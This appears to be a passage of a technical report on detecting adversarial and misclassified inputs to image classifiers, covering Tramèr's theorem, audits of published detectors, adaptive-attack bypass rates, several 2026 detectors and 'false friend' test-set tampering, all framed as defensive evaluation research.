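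The failure that matters for safety is a label that is wrong and not flagged. An attacked scan that keeps its right label does no harm, and an attacked scan that the rule flags costs only a review. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, turns this into a definition. A detector, meaning a classifier with the option to flag, is robust at distance ε on an input x if

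- it accepts x and labels it correctly, and
- for every input within ε of x, it either gives the right label or flags the input.

The robust risk is the share of inputs for which either condition fails. The first condition rules out a detector that flags everything. It also makes a false flag on a clean input a full failure, which is stricter than most rules that assign penalties to errors.

### Tramèr's theorem

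Tramèr proves that flagging an attacked input is easier than labelling it correctly by only a factor of two in the size of the change. Any detector that is robust at distance ε on some share of inputs can be converted into a classifier that never flags and is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share.

The classifier works as follows when it receives an input x′, which an attacker may have changed:

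1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it flags x′, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean input x, and x′ lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x′, its label is right because x′ is within ε of x. If the detector flags x′, the search will find an accepted input, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepts that input, its label is also right.

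An example on a line shows why the robust distance is halved. Suppose a malignant scan sits at 0, and the detector says "malignant" up to 3, flags everything from 3 to 8, and says "benign" beyond 8. The detector is robust at a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the scan to 4, the detector flags it, and a search for accepted points within 4 covers 0 to 8, where all of them are labeled "malignant". If the attacker moves it to 5, the same search reaches 9 and may return "benign". Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

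The theorem also holds in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that flags an input whenever the classifier labels some point within ε/2 of it differently. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked input with a wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of that input would then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between it and the clean original. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, so a wrong label there contradicts the assumption that the classifier is robust.

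This second detector is the input-margin rule with a threshold of ε/2. The reverse theorem therefore shows that flagging inputs close to the boundary is a sound defence when the classifier is already robust. On the networks that Yan and Weng tested, the median margin of correct predictions was a few thousandths at most. A rule meant to withstand changes of 8/255 would need a threshold of 0.016, and would flag most correct predictions on those networks.

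### Checking published detectors

Readers can use the theorem to judge a reported result quickly, by converting the detector's figures into a robust accuracy at ε and checking whether any known classifier does as well at ε/2. If none does, the detector would be a breakthrough in classification, so its test was probably too weak.

Most papers do not report the robust risk, so Tramèr bounds it by adding three rates:

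robust risk ≤ false alarms on clean inputs + missed attacks + errors on clean inputs

The audit could not include papers that give only an AUROC, because no useful bound follows from it. Of the 14 detectors in the audit, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known at the time. Earlier sections described three of those 12.

| Detector | Images | Attack limit ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
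|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | 67% | 54% |
| Combined p-values (Raghuram and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |

For the last row, the detector flagged 20% of clean images and missed 19% of attacks, and the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. Subtracting these three figures from 100% leaves 56%. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes so large that an attacker could often have replaced a digit with a different one. No detector could withstand that, so their attack can't have been close to the strongest possible.

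Some of the 12 cases are more suspicious than others. One detector implied a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, and a gap that small proves little. The best classifiers also improve, so checking a new detector requires current figures for them.

The check cannot refute a result, for two reasons. First, the search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network, so the classifier exists in theory but would be far too slow to use. A detector could therefore be as good as reported without yielding a practical robust classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody has found a way to turn extra computation into robustness, that training data seems to be what is lacking, and that the construction needs no more data than the detector did. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is an observation about current methods. Second, the proof needs a measure of distance for which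 two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't have this property, so the theorem does not apply to stickers or painted lines.

Results for methods with mathematically proven robustness closely match the theorem. One classifier is provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under any change of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector is provably robust on 37% at 8/255. When both limits are doubled, the figures are 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

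### Why adaptive tests are the standard

Tramèr attributes most of the implausible results to researchers testing their detectors only on fixed attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner showed how much that knowledge matters in 2017 by bypassing ten published detectors, most of which had done well against attackers unaware of them.

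Recent results confirm this for several of the scores in this report. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked each detector through its own score, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. They set every threshold to flag about 5% of clean images. The table gives the bypass rate, which is the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
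|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Trained detector on internal activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

These detectors are close to useless against an attacker who knows about them. Capelli and colleagues argue that scores based on internal activations resist attacks better by design, since an attack that makes the output wrong may still leave traces in earlier layers. The last two rows suggest that this holds only if the attacker doesn't target those layers too.

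Failing an adaptive test proves that a detector can be evaded, but passing one shows only that this particular attack failed. Raghuram and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, and their result was still implausible. An attack may fail because its search was poor rather than because the detector is good. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore also report how often their attacks fooled the classifier, which was at least 96.4% of the time, and use several attacks that their detector was not trained on.

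### One criterion for both kinds of error

A system can't know in advance whether an error will be natural or adversarial, so a single score that catches both would be useful, and researchers have tried several candidates.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, defined any misclassified input as adversarial, including natural errors. Their score is the share of an input's copies that receive a different label after small random changes. For handwritten digits, it averaged 0.13% on correctly classified images, 3.7% on natural errors and between 4.9% and 10.4% on four kinds of attack. The detector keeps making copies until it has enough evidence that the share is above or below a threshold. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 69% of the natural errors, 79% to 97% of the attacks and 3.6% of the correct predictions.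 On CIFAR-10, it flagged more of the natural errors (89%) than of the attacks (57% to 77%).

The detector's 95% confidence level applies only to whether the share of changed labels exceeds the threshold, not to the chance of catching an error. The detector missed 31% of the misclassified digits. The tests also took their natural errors from the training images and included no attacks adapted to the detector.

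Bahat and colleagues compare the softmax probabilities p of an image with the probabilities q of one altered copy, such as its mirror image:

score = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

A scan with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 gets a score of 0.007 if its mirror image has 0.77 and 0.23, and 0.37 if its mirror image has 0.40 and 0.60. The score had an AUROC of 0.966 on ImageNet against attackers unaware of the detector. Its AUROC for natural errors was 0.852, only slightly better than MSP's 0.842.

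To detect natural errors better, they trained a small network on the logits of the original input and several altered copies, which raised the AUROC to 0.875. A trained detector is easier to fool, so they recommend this one only where there is no attacker, and the same idea needs a different detector where there is one. An attacker might also make the trained detector reject correct predictions until the system becomes unusable.

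Bahat and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary images. The mirror-image detector let through 2% of attacks that ignored it and 100% of those that took it into account. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.12 before computing the score cut the second figure to 53%, and the attacks that still succeeded needed changes about ten times as large, which a person looking at the images could see. The attacker in this test had to produce one particular wrong label. When any wrong label would do, the changes were much smaller and not easy to see.

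Gorbett and Blanchard trained a linear classifier on the feature vector and the sorted softmax probabilities to separate correct predictions from four kinds of error: natural errors, corrupted images, unknown classes and attacks. On unmodified networks, its AUROC for all four together was 0.969 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.925 for MSP, and 0.931 on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 0.886. Most of the gain came from corrupted images, unknown classes and attacks. For natural errors alone, the linear classifier scored slightly higher than MSP on CIFAR-10 (0.939 against 0.930) and slightly lower on the reduced ImageNet (0.847 against 0.860).

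The combined detector also failed on the very confident attacks mentioned above, because it had learned that errors tend to have low confidence. The features contained the evidence needed to detect these attacks, since a detector trained only on them caught nearly all of them. The combined detector also depended on training examples of each kind of error. When Gorbett and Blanchard left one simple attack out of the training data, the AUROC on that attack fell from 0.999 to 0.822.

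### Multi-layer confidence scoring

The method of Capelli and colleagues, MACS, needs no examples of attacks. It checks whether the network arrived at its label in the usual way, layer by layer:

1. For each chosen layer, compress the layer's input to a short list of numbers and group the training images into clusters.
2. Record how often each cluster contains each class. A new image's clusters then give a rough set of class probabilities at every layer, called its map.
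3. For each class, average the maps of training images that the network classified correctly and confidently.
4. Score a new image by the cosine similarity between its map and the average map of its predicted class. A low similarity is suspicious.

Suppose that malignant scans typically have a probability of malignancy of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 at three successive layers. A new scan with 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90 has a similarity of 0.997 to this typical pattern. An attacked benign scan might have 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90, because the attack changes the classification only at the last layer. Its similarity is 0.83, although both scans have the same probability at that layer.

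Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100. They set each threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, then measured the share of errors it accepted, so a lower share is better. These results are for a vision transformer. BIM and PGD are the attacks that push the classifier toward high confidence.

| Score | Natural errors | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
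| MACS | 55% | 51% | 53% | 30% | 23% |
| MSP | 57% | 69% | 71% | 30% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | 75% | 37% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

MACS performs the most evenly of the three, but it still accepts about half of the natural errors and half of the confident attacks. Its AUROC for natural errors is 0.87, lower than MSP's 0.90. On an older convolutional network, it accepted 73% to 77% of the confident attacks, while feature squeezing accepted 28% to 32%. MACS roughly doubles the computing time on the transformer, whereas feature squeezing, as tested, took about 180 times as long as the classifier.

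None of the four attacks was designed to evade MACS. An attacker who knew about MACS would try to make the maps at every layer resemble those of the wrong class. The results for other activation scores give little reason to assume that this is harder than fooling the last layer, though it may be.

### Detectors from 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed their own detector with adaptive attacks in mind. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images that attack both networks at once. The verifier learns to recover the original label. The suspicion score is

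s(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

and each predicted class has its own threshold, set to flag 5% of clean images. Under adaptive attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel, the bypass rate was 51% to 57% on the three image collections, compared with 97% or more for the scores in the earlier table. The rate was similar for attacks of this type that the verifier had not met in training.

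When the attack limited the Euclidean size of the change instead, the bypass rate was 96% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on house numbers, but only 38% on STL-10. The method is named for its "signatures", patterns of activation typical of each class, but these did not help detection. Leaving them out lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, though it also made the verifier somewhat less accurate on clean images. Training on adaptive attacks mattered much more, since without it the bypass rate was 99.8%.

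The result passes Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate is 7.0%, the false-alarm rate is 5.6% and the bypass rate is 57.2%. Together these imply a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255. The best classifier in the audit reached 79% at half that distance, so the figures are believable and suggest that better detectors are possible.

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, report much better results for a detector that protects CLIP. Three small networks score each image using CLIP's internal features, and the detector flags the image only if the average score passes a threshold and a separate linear classifier also flags it. The detector flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images and caught between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks, depending on the attack. The next best method caught as few as 59% of one kind of attack.

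But all these attacks targeted only CLIP, so VoteAlign has not been tested against an adaptive attack. Its results therefore can't be compared with the verifier's.

| Detector | Ordinary images flagged | Successful attacks missed | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACS (transformer) | 5% of correct predictions | 23–53% | No |
| Verifier, limit per pixel | 5.1–5.6% | 51–57% | Yes |
| Verifier, Euclidean limit | 5.1–5.6% | 38–96% | Yes |
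| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 0–0.52% | No |

VoteAlign also shows how different detecting attacks can be from detecting errors. In the main test, CLIP labelled 3,066 of 5,000 photographs correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. If the attack nearly always succeeded, CLIP misclassified well over a third of the photographs without any attack. The 100,000 normal images would then include more than 30,000 natural errors, of which VoteAlign can have flagged at most 27. This counts as success for VoteAlign, which is meant to detect only attacks, but a hospital that used it as its only flag would miss almost every natural error.

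*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of inputs instead of single ones. It compares a batch with a reference set of clean images by measuring how widely the feature vectors spread and how they respond to random noise. To set the threshold, it shuffles the two sets together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance, which keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. With changes of up to 4/255, the method detected nearly every attacked batch of only ten images, and the paper reports that it also withstood an adaptive attack.

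A flagged batch does not show which of its inputs are attacked. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a hospital that checks 1,000 scans a day in batches of ten would hold back about five clean batches, or 50 scans, each day. A harmless change, such as a new scanner, may also set off the alarm. The method is better suited to warning that something has changed, so that the system can check each scan more strictly.

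### False friends

Small changes to an input can also make a classifier label it correctly when it would otherwise get it wrong. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call the changed input a hypocritical example and whoever makes the change a false friend. During testing, such changes can make a poor classifier look good enough to deploy.

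They altered test images by at most 8/255 per pixel and measured accuracy before and after.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, good training data | 94.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 90% of training labels wrong | 9.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, good training data | 76.6% | 99.96% |
| Simple network, CIFAR-10, never trained | 8.6% | 99.6% |

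A classifier that has learned nothing can therefore appear nearly perfect. Training the network to resist attacks reduces the problem but does not remove it. On networks trained that way, a false friend succeeded more often than an attacker seeking a specific wrong label.

Tao and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A developer may collect test images from the internet that someone has already altered. Or a car may have to pass a test on a fixed route where someone posing as a road cleaner has altered the signs. Checking the labels would not reveal either alteration, because the labels are right. The methods described earlier for finding label errors would not help either, because the classifier agrees with the labels.

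The same trick works against a flagging rule, even if the false friend corrects only some of the errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs and the rule catches 60. If a false friend corrects the 40 that the rule misses, the test shows 60 errors, all of them flagged. The usual calculation then puts the miss rate below 4.9% with 95% confidence, but the true rate is 40%. Altering the calibration images would do similar damage, because a certified threshold would then accept more labels than it should.

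The statistics can't correct for this, because they are valid only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. A team therefore has to protect the inputs as well as the labels. It can record test images with its own equipment, store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file at capture, and check the file against that fingerprint before every test. It can also collect a second, smaller test set through a separate channel. If a classifier scores 100% on the main set and 94% on the second, the team should find out why before trusting any measurement of the flagging rule.
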